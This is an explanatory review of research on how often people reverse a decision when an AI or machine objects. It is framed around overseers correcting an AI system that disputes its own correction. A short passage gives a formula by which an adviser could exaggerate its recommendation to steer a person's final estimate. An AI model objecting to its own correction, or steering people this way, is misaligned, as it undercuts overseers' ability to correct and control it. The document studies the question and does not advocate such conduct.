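# How often people reverse a decision when an AI objects

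## How reversals are defined and measured

Suppose an overseer of an AI system, meaning a person with authority to correct, retrain, restrict or switch it off, decides to correct it, and the system responds that the correction is a mistake. The overseer then goes ahead or drops the decision. Most of the evidence on how often people drop a decision comes from other tasks, such as estimating quantities, reading X-rays, spotting fake reviews and prescribing drugs. The sequence of events in those tasks is much the same, because a person has made a decision, or is about to carry one out, and a machine produces an objection. The term "objection" covers anything from a bare disagreement to an alert, an argument or a plea. The machine in those tasks usually has no stake in the answer, which limits how far the results apply to an AI that objects to its own correction.

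### Decide, see the machine's answer, decide again

In the standard experiment, a participant commits to an answer, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system, and *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits it to Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley (1995). The early studies used human advisers, and later ones used machines.

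Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, gave 89 participants an estimation task. In each trial, the participant saw a rectangle filled with orange and blue pixels and marked the proportion of the two colours on a slider. The participant then saw a bot's estimate on a second scale, responded again, and saw the true proportion. Over many trials, this feedback lets people learn how often the bot has been right, or how close it has come.

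Other experimenters deliberately withhold feedback. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2021) asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes. They told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate and never revealed the right answers. Participants could rely only on the stated accuracy and what they already believed about the adviser, so the two experiments measure rather different things despite their similar steps.

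Few participants in these studies are experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

### Counting reversals

The reversal rate is the share of cases in which the decision-maker switches to the machine's side, counted only where the two disagreed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, write the same quantity as a conditional probability:

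Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They leave it undefined where the two answers match. Raees and Papangelis list it as the "switch fraction", again with disagreements in the denominator.

The restriction matters because people rarely reverse a decision when the AI agrees with them. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants whose first answer matched the AI's switched in 6 of 375 cases. Agreement also doesn't show whether the AI influenced the person. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) that a person who gives the same answer as the AI may have relied on it or reached that answer alone.

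A reversal rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated over all decisions or only those where the person and the AI disagreed. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had eight veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, record a provisional diagnosis, and then look at an AI's reading. The radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which is 0.7% of the total but 5% of the disagreements. Most findings are absent in most dogs, and the radiologists and the AI mostly agreed that they were absent, so the rate over all diagnoses mainly reflects the large number of easy cases. The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings, but this isn't evidence of heavy deference, since they rarely gave way when they disagreed with it.

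A reversal is harmful when the person gives up a correct decision for the AI's wrong one, and helpful when they switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. People who keep their original answer may likewise be right or wrong to do so. Von Felten and colleagues call harmful reversals "over-reliance", but researchers do not use that term consistently. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, it also covers people who had the same wrong answer as the AI from the start and so reversed nothing.

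The rate of harmful reversals also depends on the denominator. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right (21% of all cases), people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong (13% of all cases), they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These figures imply that people reversed their decision in roughly 29% of disagreements. Harmful reversals made up 20% of the disagreements in which the person had been right, about 8% of all disagreements, or under 3% of all cases. All three percentages correctly describe the same behaviour, so comparing studies requires checking which one each reports.

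### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who first estimates 150, is advised that the answer is 163, and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Studies commonly find an average weight between 0.2 and 0.3, so on average people give their own first estimate more than twice the weight they give the adviser's.

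The weight can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when a person moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. If the advice is very close to the first estimate, the denominator is close to zero, and a small change can produce a large weight. For example, a first estimate of 150, advice of 151 and a final answer of 155 give a weight of 5. Vodrahalli and colleagues cut off values beyond that size.

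A bigger problem is that averages can hide reversals. Love and colleagues describe a participant who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30%. This participant's mean weight on advice is 0.3, the same as that of someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice on every trial, but only the first ever abandons a decision. Love and colleagues also recount earlier work by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, who plotted individual trials and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that people mix keeping their own answer, averaging it with the advice, and adopting the advice.

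Weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, so a weight of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of people reversed their decision. Suppose a slider shows which city someone thinks is in a picture, from 0 ("definitely San Francisco") to 100 ("definitely Chicago"). Someone who starts at 20, sees advice of 80 and moves to 40 has a weight of advice of 0.33 but still thinks the picture shows San Francisco. Similarly, an overseer may become less sure about a correction but still carry it out.

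### Three designs that answer different questions

In the experiments described so far, people see the AI's advice after they have committed to a decision. In many others, they see it from the start, next to the case. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, identified 131 interaction sequences. In 67 of them people saw the advice from the start, and in 28 they first gave their own judgment. Other studies compare a group that works with the AI's advice with a separate group that works without it.

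Researchers can observe a reversal only when people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. If the advice is on the screen from the beginning, the unaided answer is never recorded, and a person who ends up sharing the AI's mistake might have made it anyway. Comparing groups with and without advice shows the average effect, but not how the advice affected each person. For example, if 70% of an unaided group answer correctly and only 60% of a group shown wrong advice do, the advice did harm on balance. Researchers can't tell from this net ten-point difference whether anyone gave up a decision they had already made or just never formed one.

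The choice of study design may also change how people behave. Fogliato and colleagues gave another eleven radiologists the AI's reading from the start. When the AI flagged a finding, these radiologists recorded it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the eight who had given their own reading first. Some of the extra agreement was with wrong advice. On the findings where experts are least likely to disagree, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 62% with the advice shown from the start and 66% with it shown afterwards. These differences are small and, with 19 participants, rather uncertain. Earlier experiments on lay people, reviewed in the same paper, had mixed results. One found that people relied less on wrong advice after giving a provisional answer, and another found no difference. Still, an overseer who has already decided on a correction resembles the radiologists who gave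 their own reading first, so results from people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own probably overstate how readily such an overseer would back down.

### When reversing is the better choice

A reversal is not necessarily an error. The table covers a yes-or-no question that a person answers correctly 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, with independent errors. It shows how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs, and what happens if the AI guesses at random.

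| | AI right 80% of the time | AI answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 35% |
| Only the person right | 14% | 35% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| **AI right, given a disagreement** | **63%** (0.24 / 0.38) | **30%** (0.15 / 0.50) |

If a person knows nothing else about the case, reversing improves their accuracy on average only when the AI is more accurate than they are. Someone who is right 70% of the time on their own would be right 80% of the time if they gave way at every disagreement with the better AI, but only 50% of the time if they did the same with the random AI.

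Real errors are rarely independent. Berger and colleagues examined cases in which one person had correctly disagreed with the AI and a second person had judged the case without seeing the AI's answer. The second person gave the same wrong answer as the AI slightly more than half the time, which suggests that some cases mislead both people and AI. Shared errors make disagreements rarer without changing who is more accurate overall. If the person and the AI in the first column disagreed in only 20 of 100 cases, the AI would have to be right in 15 of those 20, or 75%, to keep its ten-point lead. Shared information can also make agreement weaker evidence than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect this overlap and finds that when it is large enough, having the AI advise them is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should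 decide alone.

People can also give way only some of the time. Berger and colleagues express an advised person's accuracy as the sum of three cases: both were right, the person was right and resisted wrong advice, or the person was wrong and took right advice. In their data, people took right advice in 34% of the cases where they were wrong, and gave way to wrong advice in 20% of the cases where they were right. For the example of a 70%-accurate person and an 80%-accurate AI, these rates give 56% + 11.2% + 8.2%, or about 75%. That is better than the person alone but worse than always following the AI.

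Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall into two parts: the loss from reversing too often or too rarely overall, and the loss from reversing in the wrong cases, which can happen even when the overall rate is ideal. They object to the common practice of counting every acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance, because a person who sensibly follows a better-informed adviser will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who sees both answers and the details of the case and maximises the expected payoff.

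A 63% chance that the AI is right favours reversing only if both mistakes do equal harm. If dropping a sound decision does twice the harm of keeping a bad one, the expected harm is 0.37 × 2 = 0.74 for reversing and 0.63 for holding firm, so the person should hold firm even though the AI is probably right. An overseer deciding whether to switch off a system that may be dangerous could well face harms at least that unequal.

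### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A recurring term in this literature is automation bias, which means following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when the output is wrong. An early source is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka and colleagues. Berger and colleagues cite it for the risk that people default to an AI's suggestions, particularly under time pressure.

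Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which studied forecasters who rejected a statistical model after seeing it err. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg, Minson and Moore coined that term in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019).

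A reversal rate alone cannot establish any of the three. Frequent reversals may be a reasonable response to a very accurate machine. Rare reversals need not reflect distaste for algorithms, because people also discount advice from other people, and the typical weight given to advice, about 0.3, comes largely from studies with human advisers. To isolate the effect of the source, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave two groups identical advice, shown beside a computer icon for one group and a person icon for the other.

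## How far people move toward an algorithm's numerical estimate

When people revise a numerical estimate after seeing an adviser's, they usually stay closer to their own number. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting and usually cite experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) for it.

A meta-analysis covering 129 samples and 17,296 participants puts the average weight of advice at 0.39, somewhat above the 0.2 to 0.3 common in older studies. Statistical checks suggest that some studies with low weights were never published, so the true average may be lower.

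How far people ought to move depends on how accurate they and the adviser are. Suppose that both make errors that average out to zero, and that the two sets of errors are independent. The weight of advice that minimises the expected squared error of the final estimate is then

best weight = (variance of the person's errors) / (variance of the person's errors + variance of the adviser's errors)

An adviser who is as accurate as the person being advised should get a weight of 0.5. An adviser whose typical error is half that person's has a quarter of the variance and should get 0.8. Someone who gives advice a weight of 0.39 is acting as if the adviser's error variance were about 1.6 times their own. That can't be right on average when the advisers come from the same population as the people they advise.

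Researchers have offered several explanations for why people discount advice. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, build on the idea that people know more of the reasons for their own judgment than for anyone else's, so their own looks better supported. Another explanation is overconfidence. A third, based on the adviser's reputation, is that people lose trust faster than they gain it and so end up discounting most advisers who sometimes err. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiment, as Love and colleagues recount it, some people first received accurate advice and others inaccurate advice, and then both groups received advice of average quality. The first group reduced the weight it gave the adviser by more than the second group increased it.

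Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies to see whether people declined the advice, adopted it outright or compromised by moving partway toward it. Compromise was the most common response overall, and outright adoption was fairly rare. In some studies, however, more people declined the advice than compromised.

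### Forecasters who had seen the algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, so they did not measure how far people moved toward an estimate. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. The participants and the model used the same eight facts about each student, such as test scores and interview quality.

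Before the paid part, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third saw both sets, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They made a single choice for all ten before seeing any of them.

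People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in two online studies, where 410 and 1,036 participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and in a laboratory study, where 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 from their own.

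Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in the smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was not always large. In the bigger airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

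Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants' confidence ratings mostly fit this explanation. In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

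In the bigger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. After seeing the model perform, people lowered their expectation of it to about 15, and after seeing their own results they lowered their expectation of themselves to about 8. Both expectations fell by about half, so at least part of the lost confidence in the model was a sensible correction of an inflated expectation.

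### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice but varied its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. People whose final guesses were accurate were entered in a raffle for $10. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and half read that the estimate was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm just averaged the guesses.

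| What participants estimated | Participants | Average weight, "algorithm" | Average weight, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

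In each experiment, including one on matchmaking, people gave advice 0.12 to 0.16 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from people. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking experiment to 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision-making, and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite result, with the human label receiving 0.14 more weight than the algorithm label.

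### Why the two results are compatible

People in Logg and colleagues' experiments never learned how accurate the algorithm was. The comparable groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies hadn't seen the model perform, and Logg and colleagues point out that these groups either preferred the model or were indifferent. Both sets of results suggest that people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm and that seeing its mistakes makes them less willing.

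In Love and colleagues' colour-estimation task, people received feedback after every trial. At first, the bot's average error was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for people on their own, and people gave its advice a weight of 0.57. The experimenters then made the advice worse, raising its average error to 5 points, and the weight fell to 0.32. When they restored the original accuracy, the weight recovered only to 0.46. Practice had made people slightly better at the task, which could justify giving the advice somewhat less weight than in the first phase. But their final answers were less accurate than in that phase, so they would have done better to trust the bot more.

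If the errors were independent, the formula above would put the best weight over 0.9 when the bot was accurate and between about 0.25 and 0.3 when it wasn't. By that standard, people gave inaccurate advice roughly the right weight and accurate advice far too little.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues without the feedback and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was practically the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. People may therefore prefer an algorithm to a stranger but still resist it when it contradicts their own answer.

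The 66% is still higher than the weights in the table would suggest. Someone who moves less than halfway toward an algorithm's estimate is treating their own as the better of the two, yet most people in this experiment bet on the algorithm over themselves, possibly because they chose before making an estimate and had no answer to defend. The instructions also described the model as sophisticated and built by experienced analysts. The tasks differ too much to tell which of these mattered, but having already committed to an answer may well be part of why people don't move further toward an algorithm's estimate.

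Experts moved less than lay people. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals on the photograph task and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and with the algorithm's advice their forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants'. Three forecasts are too few to judge accuracy well, and for one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that happened. The evidence that the professionals resisted both kinds of advice is stronger, and this resistance does not look like a dislike of algorithms in particular.

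*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent synthesis, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and also found preferences in both directions. People favoured AI over humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. The preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour, so attitude surveys probably overstate how far people will move toward its advice.

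Numerical estimation is mostly the kind of task on which people would be expected to favour AI. The dating experiment fits this account less well, unless people thought a stranger's taste could be predicted from averages.

### Company AI, personal AI and a human expert

The studies by Dietvorst, Logg and their colleagues predate the spread of AI assistants. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play city managers for a university course assignment. In each round, participants forecast a quantity such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw a recommendation, made a final forecast and learned the outcome. The recommendation appeared to come from a company-style AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the experimenters had written all the numbers in advance.

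The average weight of advice was 0.38 for the company AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Each source came with different tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show whether the label had an effect. The results suggest that people who are used to AI still give more than half the weight to their own forecast.

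Even that depends on the method of averaging. Liu and Sinchaisri also fitted a single weight for each source across all rounds, and obtained 0.65 for the company AI and 0.55 for each of the others. This method counts a round more heavily when the advice was further from the person's first forecast, so the higher figures imply that people moved proportionally further when the disagreement was large. With only two rounds per person and source, the estimates are imprecise, and the company AI's weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79.

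When both AI systems gave advice at once, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the company AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the person's own first forecast. The combined weight of the two AI systems was therefore 0.65.

These weights apply only to advice that people have seen. In other rounds, participants had to type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. With a four-character code, they saw it 51% of the time. Over ten such rounds with codes of various lengths, 20 of the 69 participants never saw a recommendation, some because they didn't try and others because they didn't enter the code in time.

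### Do people move too little?

People usually move less toward an algorithm's estimate than they should for the sake of accuracy. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human adviser as one person picked at random from 314, and the algorithm as drawing on the estimates of all 314. The most accurate approach would give a single person's estimate a weight of about 0.5 and an average of 314 estimates a weight of nearly 1. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell much further short of the ideal weight with it, by 0.66 compared with 0.26.

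Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same tendency in fact-checking, where people classified statements as true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities were calibrated, so anyone who followed the AI on statements it rated 90% likely to be true would be right about 90% of the time. When the AI's probability was close to 0 or 1, participants who saw it were right significantly less often than they would have been by following it.

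Such a shortfall can come from overconfidence in one's own evidence or from distrust of the AI, and the final answers alone do not show which. Suppose the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, while a person's own evidence favours "false" by 2 to 1. Combining the two correctly gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "true", or 67%. An overconfident person who treats their own evidence as favouring "false" by 6 to 1 puts the chance at 40%. Someone who judges their own evidence correctly but distrusts the AI, and treats its 80% as only 60%, puts the chance at 43%, so both people answer "false".

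The difference appears when the AI's figure rises to 90%. The overconfident person goes from 40% to 60% and now answers "true". The distrustful person, who discounts the AI's evidence by the same proportion as before, goes only from 43% to about 49%. Overconfident people therefore respond fully to a change in the AI's figure but put too much weight on their own evidence, while distrustful people respond too little to the AI.

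To make this comparison, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know how good people's own evidence was. They used both cases that people judged without the AI and cases in which people saw its probability to estimate how people combined their own evidence with the AI's prediction to form a belief. People responded about as strongly to the AI's predictions as they should have, but far too strongly to their own evidence. This overconfidence explained almost all of the shortfall.

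The estimate assumes that everyone uses the same rule, and that seeing the AI's figure affects what people notice for themselves only by changing how much effort they make. In an earlier study of medical diagnosis, Agarwal and colleagues named distrust of the AI as the cause, so the cause may vary with the task or the people. The newer result fits Logg and colleagues' finding that confidence in the algorithm stayed the same when people's own estimate was the alternative. If overconfidence is the main cause, evidence that people's own judgment is unreliable will do more to change their minds than evidence that the AI is reliable.

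Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is best to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probabilities on those uncertain cases added almost nothing. They also estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, people would handle a much smaller but still substantial share of the cases, yet the combination would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

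All these benchmarks assume that the advice is an honest attempt at the right answer. Discounting offers some protection when it isn't, but less than one might think, because an adviser who knows how far people move can exaggerate. Liu and Sinchaisri work out the best recommendation for an adviser who wants the final estimate to land on a chosen target:

recommendation = first estimate + (target − first estimate) / weight of advice

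If a person starts at 100 and gives advice a weight of 0.4, an adviser who wants them to finish at 140 should recommend 200, because the person will move 40% of the way there. This works only if the weight stays the same as the advice becomes more extreme. In Love and colleagues' experiment it often did. A constant weight, however far the advice lay from the first answer, best described 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two phases with accurate advice. But that advice was never far from the truth, and participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they would soon notice if an adviser exaggerated.

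## Target identification when a robot or an AI disagrees

Someone deciding whether an aircraft or a building belongs to an enemy has only two answers to choose from, so when a machine disagrees, they either keep their first answer or reverse it. They can't move partway toward the machine's answer, as they could when estimating a number.

People have died both because operators rejected a machine's output and because they relied on it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003 partly to errors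 in the system's automated identification and a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

Reversal rates have varied widely across experiments on target identification. In one, students reversed 58% of their identifications when a robot disagreed. In another, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point switched after 14% of the recommendations they received. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers counted.

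### A robot that disagrees at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated an armed drone's flights over 12 destinations, some occupied by enemy fighters and others by civilians. At each destination, the participant saw eight aerial photographs, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

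The robot then gave its own identification, disagreeing on half of the trials regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant identified the target again and gave a new confidence rating. The robot responded to this second answer too, so anyone who had stuck to their view heard the objection twice. The participant then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

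To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so a participant couldn't protect the innocent by always withdrawing. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. It also falsely claimed to analyse the images.

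In Experiment 1, 135 university students worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of the same robot on a screen. This made no detectable difference to how often they reversed their identifications. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications. In 61.9% of these cases, they finally fired on a target they had first called civilian or spared one they had first called an enemy. When the robot agreed, they reversed only 1.2% of their identifications.

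The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time. Following random advice could be expected to lower their accuracy, but the students were more likely to reverse an answer when it was wrong. Assuming that first answers were as accurate on the trials with a disagreement as on the others, they reversed about 53% of their correct identifications and 72% of their incorrect ones. If they had reversed both equally often, their accuracy would have dropped further, to about 46%.

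Initial confidence helps to explain which students reversed their answer when the robot objected. Those who reversed had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Students who reversed were no more confident afterwards, averaging 48. Those who kept their answer lost about 9 points of confidence, so the objection affected them too.

After the last trial, the students rated the robot's intelligence at about 4 on a five-point scale. Those who gave higher ratings had reversed their decisions more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people gave way because they thought the robot was competent, and not just out of deference. But the students rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it as intelligent because they had already followed it.

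Experiment 2 moved the task online, with 423 American adults whose average age was 42. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed, and 66.7% of their decisions about whether to kill. Their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Confidence was again higher among those who kept their answer (67) than among those who reversed it (50). Participants also rated the machine's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They were wrong to believe the machine was better, but given that belief, it was reasonable to defer to it.

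Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed half the time. But to infer this, people would need some idea of their own accuracy. If someone is right 72% of the time, a perfect adviser would object on 28% of trials, so objections on half of them would suggest a fault. A perfect adviser would also object half the time if the person were only guessing. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't tell which case applied to them.

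In both experiments, people were more willing to abandon an initial judgment of "enemy" than one of "civilian" when the robot disagreed. The robot's objections were therefore more likely to stop a strike than to cause one.

### Aircraft identification by cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants first did five untimed practice rounds and learned immediately after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft.

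After most of these answers, participants read a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants then confirmed or changed their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no recommendation and couldn't change their answer.

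People switched in 23% of the 80,158 rounds with a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets switched in 14% of rounds with a recommendation, and the young adults in 23%. Both figures include rounds in which the recommendation matched the person's first answer, so neither measures how often people switched after a disagreement.

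The article also gives a second set of switching rates, 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the young adults, without a denominator. These rates are about half as large as the first set, so they evidently measure something else and are useful only for comparison with one another. By this measure, the cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The young adults' rates were nearly the same in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group responded very differently to the AI than to the human analyst.

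Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, because people should put more trust in a system that has passed more tests. In this experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding sensibly to misleading information. An assurance of testing can therefore make trained people more likely to give way to a system, even if its accuracy doesn't justify it.

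Kahn and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong advice in the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. They estimated that when the AI was wrong, the young adults followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. These rates are out of all cases in which the AI was wrong, including those in which the person had made the same mistake and so had nothing to reverse. In the practice rounds, the young adults were right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If their first answers were about as accurate in the easier rounds, the young adults reversed roughly a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed, and the cadets roughly a tenth.

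The same article reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison is probably misleading, because the 45% seems to include people who had no reason to switch, since the AI had correctly agreed with them. The percentage is based on 1,592 rounds for the young adults and 516 for the cadets, about as many as one would expect if it covered every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed.

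### Counting both experiments the same way

The aircraft advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted people about half the time, however accurate they were. In the drone experiments, people almost never switched when the advice agreed with them. If the same was true with the aircraft advice, nearly all the switching followed a disagreement, and the reversal rate was about twice the published switching rate.

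*What's the Difference?* (2026) reports the figures needed to check this reasoning, from a later experiment on a different task. People chose a diagnosis and then heard an AI voice assistant confirm or contradict it. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it confirmed their choice. Over all trials the rate was 23.5%, almost the same as in the aircraft survey.

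The table puts the drone and aircraft experiments on the same footing. The figures marked "about" are estimates that follow from this reasoning.

| Task and participants | Switches, all trials with advice | Reversals, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes, 135 students | about 30% | 58% |
| Drone strikes, 423 US adults | about 35% | 67% |
| Aircraft, 702 young adults | 23% | about 46% |
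| Aircraft, 236 West Point cadets | 14% | about 28% |

The students in the drone experiment reversed their decisions about twice as often as the cadets. The young adults in the aircraft survey had a reversal rate closer to the students' than to the cadets'.

### What explains the remaining difference

One likely reason is that people in the drone experiment couldn't recheck the evidence. The symbol had appeared for less than a second, so when the robot objected they had only their memory of it. In the aircraft task, the easier pictures contained enough detail to work out the answer, while the harder ones hid one feature completely. People in the nine-country survey switched about 3 percentage points more often on the harder ones, or about 7 points counting only disagreements. That effect is fairly small, but many participants may have been unable to use the evidence even when they had it,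 since the young adults' practice scores were barely better than chance.

An Australian experiment tests more clearly what happens when people can see the answer for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who approached or walked past the patrol. The person had a gun in some clips and only a phone or a camera in others. Some clips had labels like those an AI object-recognition system produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

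The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight. Because the labels were visible from the start, the experiment measured the AI's influence on decisions, not how often cadets reversed them. With 81 participants, it could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result fits the idea that people give a machine's objection less weight when they can check the facts themselves.

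Practice with feedback also mattered. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right switched after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Feedback can therefore make people more or less likely to switch, depending on what they learn from it about their own ability. The drone experiment had a single practice trial, in which the robot always agreed with the participant, so people began the real trials with little idea of how good they were.

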